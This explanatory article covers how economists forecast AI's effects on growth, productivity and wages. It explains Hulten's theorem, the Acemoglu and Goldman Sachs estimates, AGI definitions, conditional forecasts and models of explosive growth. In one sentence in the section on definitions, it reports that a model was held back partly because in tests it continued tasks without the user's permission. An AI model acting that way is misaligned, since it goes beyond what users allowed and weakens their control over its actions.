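# Forecasting the economic effects of human-level and superhuman AI

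## The parts of a forecast about human-level AI

Economists, professional forecasters, investors and AI companies have published widely differing estimates of what AI would do to output, wages and jobs as it approached or passed human ability. One projection from the Wharton Budget Model, cited in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026), is that AI will add less than 0.04 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the long run. At the other end, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) assesses how likely world output is to grow by more than 30 percent a year at some point before 2100. The gap comes partly from disagreement about economics and partly from forecasters assuming different levels of AI capability. The low figures mostly concern AI not far from today's, while the high ones concern AI that can do almost anything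 a person can. People often leave out these assumptions when they repeat the numbers.

### Output, productivity and pay

*Gross domestic product (GDP)*, from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, defines GDP as the value of what a country's firms and government produce, less the value of what they use up in producing it. A loaf of bread counts, but the flour in it isn't counted again. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes. GDP per person divides GDP by population, which makes it a better guide to how rich people are. US GDP grew by 4.06 percent a year from 1951 to 1973, but the population was growing faster then than it is now, so the same GDP growth today would raise GDP per person more.

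Output can grow because people work more hours or because firms buy more machines. Whatever growth those two leave unexplained is total factor productivity, or TFP. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sets out the sum in BLS's *Office of Productivity and Technology*:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour's share of income × growth of labour)

BLS's *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports that the output of private nonfarm businesses rose 2.6 percent in 2025, while their capital rose 2.7 percent and their labour 1.1 percent. With weights of about 0.4 for capital and 0.6 for labour, the inputs account for 1.7 points of that growth, which leaves 0.8 percent for total factor productivity (TFP) after rounding. TFP grew 0.6 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 and 1.0 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, so a forecaster who expects AI to add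 one percentage point to annual TFP growth expects the recent rate to double. TFP growth is the part of output growth that capital and labour don't explain, so better management and larger factories raise it too, as well as new technology.

The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers. Growth models usually set it at 60 percent or two-thirds. In the official series for US nonfarm businesses, which divides workers' earnings by the value of output, it was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Over the preceding year, output per hour rose 2.1 percent and real hourly pay rose 1.0 percent. These figures do not show whether AI played a part, but they show that output can grow faster than pay, so a forecast of GDP is not enough to forecast wages.

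The smallest unit in most economic models of AI is the task, a piece of work that either a person or a machine can do. A lawyer's job consists of tasks such as reading contracts, calling clients and arguing in court. AI automates a task when it does the task in the worker's place, and augments the worker when it helps with a task the worker still does.

### Levels and growth rates

US income per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out (Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). Growth held at that rate through electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Davidson finds that growth has been similarly steady in the richest countries, though world growth has sped up a great deal over the past 10,000 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two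 at least* (2026) raises the possibility that the economy needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent. AI might then be the next invention in the line. Jones thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, so the record gives forecasts a starting point but does little to settle whether growth will stay at 2 percent.

People are poor at judging compound growth by intuition. A forecast that a country will be twice as rich in 15 years sounds revolutionary, but it is the same as a forecast of 4.7 percent growth a year, which sounds only a little better than the postwar boom. Becoming ten times as rich in 15 years takes growth of 16.6 percent a year. The annual rate is the 15th root of the multiple, minus one: 2^(1/15) − 1 = 0.047, and 10^(1/15) − 1 = 0.166.

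| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 |
| 2.5% | 28 | 1.4 |
| 3.5% | 20 | 1.7 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2.0 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |

For small rates there is a shortcut: divide 70 by the percentage to get the doubling time.

A forecaster can also expect AI to raise the level of GDP without a lasting change in its growth rate. Suppose the economy would grow 2 percent a year without AI. If AI makes it 10 percent larger, and the gain arrives evenly over ten years, growth runs at about 3 percent for that decade and then returns to 2 percent. If AI instead raises growth to 3 percent permanently, the economy is about the same size after ten years as in the first case. After fifty years, it is 63 percent larger than it would have been without AI, compared with 10 percent in the first case. "AI will add a point to growth" could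 describe either case, so the forecast should include how long the extra growth will last.

A forecast also needs a baseline for measuring gains, usually called the no-AI path, which is the course the economy would take without further AI. Nobody will ever observe this path. Typical baselines from government agencies and private forecasters put US GDP growth at 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run, but these may already include some allowance for AI.

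### From ability to income

A forecast about human-level AI has three parts: what AI will be able to do, how widely firms and households will use it, and how that use will affect output and incomes. Karger and colleagues complain that public debate conflates such questions. Their survey, whose results appear in a later section, separated capability from the other two by describing only what AI could do by 2030. They told respondents that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work might delay its use.

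Whether AI has an ability depends partly on cost. Karger and colleagues counted an ability as achieved only if AI could do the work as cheaply and as reliably as people do now. A system that drafted a perfect contract for $10,000 would be a technical achievement, but it would threaten few lawyers' jobs.

Many economists expect the delay to come at the second link, use. Asked why strong AI might do little for growth, the economists in the survey most often named slow and uneven diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to show up in productivity. In the draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham, an economist who has worked at OpenAI, doubts that a lag of this kind would hold back AI that could do every human task. Suppose that the output such AI makes possible doubles every year, while actual output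 closes only 3.5 percent of the gap each year, a rate that would take 20 years to halve a fixed gap. After five years, potential output is 32 times its starting level, and actual output is nearly three times its starting level. The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on the questionable assumption that firms keep closing the same fraction of the gap however fast it widens, when hiring, building and rewriting rules may each have a top speed.

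The third link, from the use of AI to its effect on output, is also uncertain. Jones notes that software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, so even free and unlimited software would raise output only by a limited amount. Economic models differ mainly in how much the effect grows as AI takes over more tasks.

### What counts as human-level

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) states that there is no agreed definition of artificial general intelligence, and that many of the existing definitions come from the companies building it. The start date of an economic forecast that begins "once we have AGI" therefore depends on the definition used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to different definitions.

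On the loosest definition, human-level AI arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that language models were already general, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports Agüera y Arcas's reasoning that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first language models were barely articulate but general. A machine can meet this definition and have almost no effect on GDP.

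OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. When the company launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model (Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) separates two conditions in the charter's definition, valuable work and autonomy, and suggests that Brockman very probably meant AI that does well-specified tasks under human supervision. Later that month OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because in tests it sometimes continued with tasks without asking the user's permission. If an employer has to pay someone to supervise an AI, it does not save the full wage of the worker the AI replaces.

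Cunningham's much stricter definition is AI that can do every task any human can do, including tasks that need rare skills and physical work through a robot. In a survey published in 2024, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when AI would outperform humans at all tasks, which is close to Cunningham's definition. The median answer was 2047. AI has advanced quickly since those researchers replied, and a new survey might well give an earlier date. Even so, AGI arrives in 2023, in 2026 or in the middle of the century, depending on which of three current definitions is used.

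Other definitions leave out physical work. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek borrow the image of a country of geniuses in a data centre from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. They mean millions of systems at or beyond the level of the brightest people in virtually all cognitive fields, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human. These systems could not lift a patient or fix a roof, so a forecast built on them should differ from one built on Cunningham's robots, even if both use the same economics.

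Some forecasters define transformative AI by its measurable effect on the whole economy, which can mislead readers. The claim that transformative AI would speed up growth is then true by definition, and the only uncertainty is whether AI of that kind will ever exist.

Below, human-level AI and AGI both mean AI that can do nearly all the work people can do, about as well and as cheaply. If a forecaster means something else, the difference should appear next to the forecast figure.

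### Four kinds of statement

An unconditional forecast is a person's all-things-considered view, which takes into account the chance of human-level AI. The median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues expects US GDP to grow 2.5 percent a year in 2045–2049. This forecast doesn't assume a world without AI, since the same economists on average gave a 61.4 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

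A conditional forecast applies only if a stated event happens. The median economist forecast 3.5 percent for the same years when asked to assume rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

A scenario is a possible future worked out in detail, and it need not have a probability. In NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Anton Korinek describes three scenarios he built with Donghyun Suh: business as usual, transformative AI after 20 years, and transformative AI after 5. In the two with transformative AI, output grows more than tenfold and wages collapse. Korinek wants policymakers to test their institutions against all three instead of relying on a single prediction, so it would be wrong to report tenfold growth and collapsing wages as his forecast.

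A model's if-then result is a deduction from its assumptions. Cunningham supposes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, that effective labour doubles every year, and that labour's share is two-thirds in the standard Cobb-Douglas production function, where output is proportional to capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3). Cunningham concludes that GDP would rise by a third each year even before capital grows, but these assumptions imply a rise of 59 percent, because 2^(2/3) is 1.59. If-then results are attractive because mathematics can settle whether they follow from their assumptions. It can't settle whether the assumptions will ever hold, a question Cunningham deliberately sets aside. Agrawal and colleagues likewise told contributors to their volume to assume that the technology exists and reason from there.

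### Adding up the states

One formula ties conditional and unconditional forecasts together. Divide the future into states of AI that do not overlap and that leave nothing out. Then:

P(outcome) = sum over all states of P(state) × P(outcome in that state)

Two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, estimate the probability of fast growth, defined as US growth averaging more than 5 percent a year in 2031–2035. Each considers the case where human-level AI arrives by 2030 and the case where it does not. Ana gives human-level AI a 30 percent chance, and puts fast growth at 40 percent if it arrives and 1 percent if it does not. Ana's overall probability is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.127, or about 13 percent. Ben gives human-level AI a 60 percent chance, but puts fast growth at only 20 percent if it arrives and 1 percent if it does not. Ben's overall probability is 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.124,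 or about 12 percent.

Ana and Ben give similar overall probabilities of fast growth but disagree about nearly every part of the forecast. If human-level AI arrives by 2030, Ana's probability of fast growth rises to 40 percent and Ben's to 20. The overall probabilities alone would not show this difference.

The formula also limits how much an unlikely state can change the total. The economists gave rapid progress an average probability of 14.0 percent, so if fast growth were certain in that state and impossible in the others, its overall probability would be 14 percent. The formula can also be used to check whether forecasts are consistent. The same weighted sum holds for average growth rates, so if forecast growth is 2.5 percent overall and 3.5 percent under rapid progress, it must average about 2.3 percent in the other states, since 0.14 × 3.5 + 0.86 × 2.3 is roughly 2.5. Karger and colleagues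 ran similar checks on each respondent's answers and went back to people whose answers were inconsistent.

That last sum is only rough because the published figures are medians, which do not add up this way. A median can be far from the average. Someone who sees a 90 percent chance of 2 percent growth and a 10 percent chance of 30 percent growth has a median forecast of 2 percent and an average forecast of 4.8 percent. A forecaster with a modest median can therefore still have serious worries or hopes about unlikely, extreme outcomes.

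### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal claim

A conditional forecast describes the worlds in which an event happens, and those worlds differ from the rest in other ways too. If economists expect 3.5 percent growth given rapid AI progress and 2.5 percent overall, the difference of one percentage point is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much AI progress would add to growth.

*Conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* gives the example of a hypothetical law and a boom in sales of Crocs. The chance of a boom is 10 percent in worlds where the president passes the law and 5 percent in worlds where he does not. The law may still have no effect on sales, since the president might pass it only after early signs that sales are taking off. Statisticians write the probability of A given that B occurs as P(A|B), and the probability of A when someone brings B about as P(A|do(B)).

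Worlds with rapid AI progress by 2030 are probably worlds where capital stayed cheap, chip factories kept running, power plants were built on time and no large war broke out. Those conditions help growth with or without AI. Suppose that AI has no effect on growth, that the economic climate is equally likely to be good or bad, and that growth is 3 percent in a good climate and 2 percent in a bad one. Suppose also that rapid AI progress happens in 40 percent of the good worlds and 10 percent of the bad ones. Then four in five of the worlds with rapid progress have a good climate, and growth in them averages 2.8 percent. In the worlds without rapid progress, growth averages 2.4 percent. A careful forecaster would report a gap of 0.4 percentage points, even though AI caused none of it. The bias can also hide part of AI's benefit. If an arms race between governments speeds AI up, for example,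 the same tension may hold growth down.

Karger and colleagues estimate how many people AI would push out of the labour force by comparing answers for the slow and rapid scenarios, but they caution that the worlds in those scenarios probably differ in more than AI. An if-then result from a model avoids this problem because the modeller changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, though the result doesn't account for anything the model omits.

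Which quantity matters depends on who is asking. An investor who wants to know what to expect after seeing rapid AI progress needs the conditional forecast, which includes the effects of cheap capital. A government deciding whether to slow AI down or speed it up needs the causal effect, and the difference between two conditional forecasts could mislead it badly.

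## Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu: forecasts for AI close to today's

Two of the most quoted estimates of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of about twenty. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), Jan Hatzius, Joseph Briggs, Devesh Kodnani and colleagues at the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT, which produce text, images and code) could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to the growth of US labour productivity, or output per hour worked. A year later Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated a gain of about 0.07 points a year in the growth of total factor productivity (TFP). Both estimates assume AI of roughly the ability that existed when the economists were writing, though people repeat them as forecasts about AI in general.

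### From cost savings to GDP

Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 2 percent of the cost of everything an economy produces, and new software makes it 30 percent cheaper. The economy can now produce what it did before with 0.6 percent less labour and capital. If firms put the freed resources to equally good use elsewhere, output rises by about 0.6 percent. In general:

productivity gain ≈ the tasks' share of GDP × average cost saving on those tasks

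Economists call this Hulten's theorem. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies a version of it to AI, assuming that AI makes individual tasks cheaper or workers better at them. To use the theorem, a forecaster needs to know which tasks AI could do, how many of those are worth handing over to it, and how much money that saves on each.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collects the inputs. Acemoglu took 20 percent of US tasks to be exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or speed them up considerably. Within ten years, he assumed, firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of the exposed tasks, which is 4.6 percent of all tasks. On those, AI would cut labour costs by 27 percent on average, a figure from early experiments with chat assistants. Labour makes up about 57 percent of the cost of the tasks,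 so the saving on total cost is smaller, about 15.4 percent. The multiplication is then:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071

That is 0.71 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percent a year. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical reply, puts the yearly figure at about 0.06 percent because Acemoglu's drafts differ slightly. If the pay of someone earning $60,000 rose in step with productivity, the gain would add about $430 to their annual pay by the end of the decade.

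The 23 percent figure is the least reliable input. It comes from a 2024 study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, and firms often have to pay for a custom computer vision system before it saves them anything. A language model that a worker can open in a browser has a much lower fixed cost, so the share of tasks worth automating could be considerably higher.

### Goldman Sachs's route

Briggs and Kodnani started from O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in over 900 occupations. The database groups work into 39 kinds of activity and rates difficulty from 1 to 7. They judged that generative AI could handle 13 of the 39 kinds, up to difficulty 4, such as reviewing a budget or completing tax forms for a small business. They ruled out jobs done mainly outdoors or by physical labour. On these assumptions AI could do a quarter of US work, with the share ranging from 46 percent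 in office and administrative support to 1 percent in the cleaning and upkeep of buildings and grounds.

Next, Briggs and Kodnani assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half of the tasks, which make up 7 percent of employment. Another 63 percent of workers would keep their jobs and become more productive, and the remaining 30 percent would be unaffected. They assumed that most of the replaced workers would find new jobs that were only slightly less productive. To estimate the gains for workers who kept their jobs, they used studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI. These studies mostly found that output per worker grew 2 to 3 percentage points a year faster after adoption.

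The estimate depends heavily on those studies, because the boost falls only from 1.5 points to 1.2 if AI replaces nobody. But firms that adopt a technology early may have been improving faster anyway, and some of their gains may be business taken from rivals, which adds nothing to GDP. Hatzius and colleagues warn that it is hard to extrapolate from older AI to generative AI.

The 1.5 points apply to the ten years that begin when about half of firms have adopted generative AI. Electric motors and personal computers took about twenty years after their breakthroughs to reach that level of adoption.

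### Where the gap comes from

Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.5 points of extra growth a year would raise output per hour by about 15 percent over ten years, while Acemoglu's estimate is a 0.71 percent rise in total factor productivity (TFP). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because firms invest more when TFP rises, so labour productivity rises by more than TFP does. In their own estimate, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel multiply TFP gains by about 1.5 to convert them into labour productivity gains.

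The table below starts from Acemoglu's calculation and changes one input at a time to a value that fits the Goldman Sachs estimate. Briggs and Kodnani did not multiply their inputs in this way, so two of the values are reconstructions. The table counts 100 percent of exposed tasks as worth automating, because the decade Briggs and Kodnani forecast begins after AI is widely adopted. It then uses a saving of 70 percent, the amount needed to reach their total.

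| Input | Acemoglu | To match Goldman Sachs | Ten-year gain if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed | 20% | 25% | 0.88% |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 100% | 3.1% |
| Labour cost saved on each task | 27% | 70% | 1.8% |
| Unit of measurement | TFP | Labour productivity | 1.1% |
| All four together | 0.71% | 15% | 15% |

The Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu estimates nearly agree on how much work AI could do, but differ on how much of it firms would hand over to AI within the forecast period and how much money they would save. Choosing between the estimates therefore requires studying how companies adopt AI as well as how AI models improve.

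Three other well-known estimates fall between those of Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu. Cunningham lists 0.15 points a year up to 2035 from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, whose projected boost then fades, and 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth in the US from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Aghion and Bunel got a median of 0.68 points from Acemoglu's formula, and 0.8 to 1.3 from comparing AI with electricity and the digital boom of the 1990s. Acemoglu's formula can give either 0.07 or 0.68, depending on how economists read the evidence for each input, which is a good reason not to put much weight on any single result.

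### The condition about ability

These forecasters all assumed that AI would stay about as capable as it was when they wrote. Briggs and Kodnani said so openly and also estimated the boost under other assumptions. If AI could only manage tasks of difficulty 2, such as skimming a short article for its main point, the boost would be 0.3 points a year. If it could manage difficulty 6, such as analysing the cost of medical care at every US hospital, the boost would be 2.9 points. The best models of 2026 can do a lot of work at difficulty 6, so the 1.5-point figure is already out of date as an estimate of what AI could do.

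Even the 2.9 case is a long way from human-level AI, which by definition can do nearly all US work. In the 2.9 case, AI can do only 27 percent of it, because the forecast keeps the same list of 13 activities and still excludes physical jobs. Adding robots raises the share to 35 percent.

Acemoglu's formula is accurate only when changes are small, and human-level AI could bring large ones. If AI could do every task and every task were worth automating, but the cost savings stayed the same, the formula would give a gain of 15.4 percent over ten years, or about 1.4 points a year. There is no reason for the savings to stay the same, though. If tasks that make up 4.6 percent of GDP became 99 percent cheaper, the formula would give a gain of 4.6 percent. The true gain would be 24 percent if people used so much more of those tasks that they kept spending the same share of income on them. It would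 be 4.8 percent if the economy needed all its tasks in fixed proportions, because the tasks that remained expensive would hold everything else back. Jones and Tonetti build on the fixed-proportions case in work covered in a later section.

The formula also leaves out the most important feature of human-level AI, which is that firms could add workers as fast as they could build computers and robots. No economy has ever been able to do this. Hulten's theorem holds the amount of labour and capital fixed, so it excludes the output of these extra workers. If AI could do every job exactly as well and as cheaply as a person, the saving on each task would be zero and the formula would give no gain. A result of 0.07 points is therefore compatible with almost any view of what human-level AI would do.

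People who reuse a forecast can easily drop conditions like these. In 2024 economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, assumed in a model that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth "for the next decade". According to Cunningham, they based the number partly on the Goldman Sachs estimate. But the decade in that estimate starts only once half of firms use the technology, and Briggs and Kodnani thought the timing so uncertain that they left the result out of Goldman Sachs' baseline forecasts. When they did give dates, they forecast smaller effects. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* predicts a first measurable effect on US GDP in 2027 and a boost to growth of 0.4 percentage points by 2034.

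### Acemoglu's caution and the replies to it

Acemoglu thinks even 0.71 percent may be too high. The experiments behind the 27 percent saving involved tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. AI has less to learn from on tasks that depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success, such as deciding which of two colleagues to promote. Allowing for these harder tasks, he lowers the ten-year gain to less than 0.53 percent. For example, the gain falls to about 0.53 percent if a third of the affected tasks are hard and save only a quarter as much as the easy ones. He also points out that some new uses of AI may have negative social value, so a rise in GDP could overstate the benefit.

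Acemoglu has said, "I don't think we should belittle 0.5 percent in 10 years," though he called the gain disappointing next to the industry's promises. His caution is reasonable for the chat assistants of 2023, but it doesn't apply to human-level AI, which could do the hard tasks too.

One criticism is that Acemoglu's total leaves too much out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* lists four ways Acemoglu says AI could raise productivity, and his total covers only two of them, automating tasks and helping workers with the tasks they keep. It omits improvements to tasks that machines already do and the creation of new tasks. Judging by history, new tasks matter a great deal. Hatzius and colleagues cite research by David Autor and others showing that 60 percent of US workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But they also cite work by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that since the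 1980s technology has displaced workers faster than it has created new roles for them. New occupations took eighty years to reach 60 percent, so omitting new tasks probably matters less for a ten-year estimate than for a forecast to 2050.

Other critics say AI's larger benefit would be faster innovation. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, whose 2023 essay Cunningham summarises, use the same rule as Acemoglu with much bigger inputs. If AI makes people who do cognitive work 30 percent more productive, and that work is 60 percent of the economy, output rises by 18 percent (0.30 × 0.60). They then add a percentage point of growth every year, because scientists and engineers are also cognitive workers and would invent things faster. After twenty years output nearly doubles, compared with a rise of 33 percent in their baseline. The extra point is an assumption and could easily be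 too high or too low, but leaving it out means assuming it is zero.

### US growth up to late 2026

US real GDP grew at a strong annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But quarterly growth varies widely. It was 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and 4 percent in the next, according to a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The bureau also revised its estimate for the latest quarter up from 3.4 percent, and that 0.9-point change is larger than most of the yearly effects that economists expect from AI.

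Some of the growth also comes from building AI rather than using it. Brown attributes part of the revision to business investment in AI and software. A data centre adds to GDP while contractors are building it, whether or not its models ever make anyone more productive.

Output per hour is a better test. It rose 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025, according to revised official figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), and 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. According to the Tribune, it has grown 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, against 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. That 0.7-point increase is within the OECD's range of 0.4 to 0.9 points for labour productivity, but the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT came out, and productivity has grown more slowly since 2024 even as AI models have become far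 more capable.

Quarterly figures are noisier still. The first official estimate of labour productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 was an annual rate of 4.9 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). For the second quarter of 2026, the Bureau first reported 1.4 percent and later revised it to 2.1. That 0.7-point revision is about seven times the roughly 0.1 points a year that Acemoglu's calculation implies for labour productivity.

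Suppose that productivity growth typically strays about one percentage point from its average in a given year, that the years are independent, and that economists somehow know what growth would have been without AI. To distinguish AI's effect from zero with reasonable confidence, they would need roughly (2 ÷ effect)² years of data, with the effect measured in percentage points. That is about two years for an effect of 1.5 points, eight years for 0.7 points, and 400 years for Acemoglu's 0.1 points.

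The data also can't test either estimate under the conditions it assumed. Acemoglu's 27 percent came from assistants much weaker than the AI firms use in 2026, so a productivity boom now would not prove his estimate wrong. Slow growth would not count against Briggs and Kodnani's estimate until about half of firms had adopted the technology. Their forecast of 0.4 points by 2034 is easier to test because it has a date, but by the same rough calculation, confirming it would take about 25 years of national figures.

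## Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu: the argument for growth of 30 percent a year

Acemoglu's formula cannot describe human-level AI because it holds the number of workers fixed. Davidson (2021) and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) drop that assumption and ask what happens if firms can buy labour the way they buy machines. Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments on both sides for the research group Epoch AI in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, which they revised in 2024. All three conclude that growth of more than 30 percent a year is plausible if AI can stand in for human labour across the economy.

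To meet that condition, AI would have to replace people in most jobs, including cutting-edge research, starting businesses, and running and upgrading factories, according to Davidson's plain-language summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). An assistant that made lawyers 30 percent faster wouldn't qualify, even if every lawyer used it. Davidson gives explosive growth a 2 percent chance if no such AI is developed.

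### The 30 percent threshold

World output has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, so 30 percent is ten times the modern rate. Erdil and Besiroglu count a year as explosive if real world output exceeds 130 percent of its highest previous level. A rebound from a war or a pandemic therefore doesn't count. A single such year is enough, so a short boom would pass the test. (A later section covers a bet on half this rate, 15 percent, by 2033.)

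Britain and the United States took 70 years to electrify, from 1880 to 1950. At ten times the speed, they would have taken seven. Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's study (not the Charles Jones quoted earlier), thinks 30 percent growth is very unlikely. Twenty-five years of it would make people about 700 times richer, which he rounds up to 1,000, while US income today is only about 100 times the level at which people starve.

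No large economy has come close to growing 30 percent a year. China sustained about 10 percent while it was catching up with richer countries, with single years of around 15 percent. Davidson replies that an economist in 1750, who had never seen growth above 0.3 percent, would have been wrong to rule out 3 percent. If growth has risen tenfold before, it could do so again. Benjamin Jones objects that the "tenfold" depends on very poor data about the distant past. If early growth was 0.03 percent, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. History securely shows only that growth once rose by about 3 percentage points. Davidson accepted part of this objection and said he was less inclined to rely on the ratio. The case for 30 percent therefore has to rest on a mechanism that could produce such growth.

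### Buying labour

Start with an economy that has a fixed number of workers. Erdil and Besiroglu use the standard production function, with a weight of 0.7 on labour:

output = technology × labour^0.7 × capital^0.3

If firms own ten times as many machines and employ the same workers, output rises by a factor of 10^0.3, which is only about 2. In Davidson's example, handing out a first billion laptops would make many people more productive, but after ten billion, the next billion would go unused. Investment comes out of output, so it also only doubles, while the stock of machines it has to maintain is ten times larger. Growth that relies on machines alone therefore fades.

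Now suppose AI can do any job. Firms can buy ten times the machines and ten times the labour, and output rises tenfold. Investment rises tenfold too, so nothing makes growth fade. The growth rate depends on how quickly an AI worker earns back what it cost:

growth rate = share of output saved × (yearly output of an AI worker ÷ cost of an AI worker)

Suppose an AI worker costs $100,000, including its computers, robot body and share of buildings and tools, and produces $100,000 of output a year. If the economy saves 20 percent of its output, each AI worker pays for a fifth of another one every year. Output then grows by 20 percent a year and doubles in 3.8 years. The table varies the cost but keeps each worker's output at $100,000 a year and saving at 20 percent.

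| Cost of one AI worker with its equipment | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 40% | 2.1 |
| $67,000 | 30% | 2.6 |
| $100,000 | 20% | 3.8 |
| $200,000 | 10% | 7.3 |
| $400,000 | 5% | 14 |

These figures assume that nothing wears out. If a tenth of the equipment wears out each year, growth in every row is 10 percentage points lower, and the economy in the last row shrinks.

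To estimate the real cost, Erdil and Besiroglu start from a rough figure of 10^15 calculations a second for the human brain. At the hardware prices they used, a computer with that capacity costs about $15,000. Assuming no improvement in technology, they calculate that growth would then pass 30 percent if the economy saved about a fifth of its output, which Western countries have often done.

Some estimates for the brain are ten times higher, which would raise the cost to $150,000 and cut growth in the same model to about 6 percent. Hardware prices halve roughly every two and a half years, so about eight years of cheaper chips would make up for that. But the $15,000 estimate leaves out robots and assumes that a rush to buy chips wouldn't raise their price. It also assumes that a chip runs for three years, so about a third of the AI workforce wears out each year. Erdil and Besiroglu say that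 with wear of about 30 percent a year, the economy would have to save 40 percent of its output, as some East Asian countries have done.

A bigger weakness is that the AI workers have so little equipment. In this model, the economy grows fastest if it spends 70% of investment on AI workers and 30% on everything else. Each $15,000 AI worker then has about $6,400 of buildings, vehicles and tools, compared with about $424,000 of capital for the average US worker, by Erdil and Besiroglu's figures. The production function assumes that extra labour can keep making up for missing equipment at the same rate, even when the amount of equipment per worker is far outside the range economists have observed.

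At the opposite extreme, suppose each AI worker needs as much equipment as a US worker has now. It would cost $439,000 with its equipment and produce about $176,000 a year, the US average in 2024. If the economy saved a fifth of its output, growth would be 8 percent a year before subtracting wear on equipment, and output would double every nine years. That would be extraordinary for a rich country but far below 30 percent, even though the AI itself costs almost nothing. To reach 30 percent, the economy would have to find ways to use many more workers with much less equipment each, or make the equipment much cheaper.

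### When output also pays for ideas

Better technology could do both. Two factories can use the same solar panel design at once, but not the same machine. If an economy copied every factory and every worker, it would produce twice as much with no new ideas. If it also doubled its research, the technology would improve, and output would more than double.

Doubling machines, workers and research raises output by an amount that depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues implies that, in the US economy, doubling research effort eventually raises total factor productivity (TFP) by about 25 percent, since 2^0.32 = 1.25. Doubling all three inputs would therefore multiply output by about 2.5.

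This makes growth speed up. After each doubling of the economy, technology is about 25 percent better, every AI worker earns back its cost sooner, and the next doubling takes about a fifth less time. If the first doubling takes 4 years, the next three take 3.2, 2.6 and 2.0 years, and infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. Economists call this hyperbolic growth. Real growth would be slower, because no economy can produce an infinite amount and research takes time to produce results. Davidson argues that a model can be useful up to the point where physical limits take over.

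In the general version, output is proportional to technology times the economy's physical inputs raised to some power β. Growth speeds up if

β + 0.32 > 1

If copying every factory and worker exactly doubles output, then β is 1 and the condition holds easily. It still holds if doubling all physical inputs raises output by only about 60 percent, or β = 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu think β is well above that threshold in real economies. However, the 0.32 comes from research done by people, and AI researchers might do better or worse.

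Davidson sees a historical precedent for accelerating growth. For thousands of years, more ideas led to more food, more food led to more people, and more people had more ideas. Growth in world output rose from about 0.03 percent a year to 0.3 percent over 6,000 years, then to 3 percent in a few centuries. Around 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Extra output no longer produced extra people, and growth in the leading economies settled at a steady rate. With AI workers, extra output would again produce extra workers.

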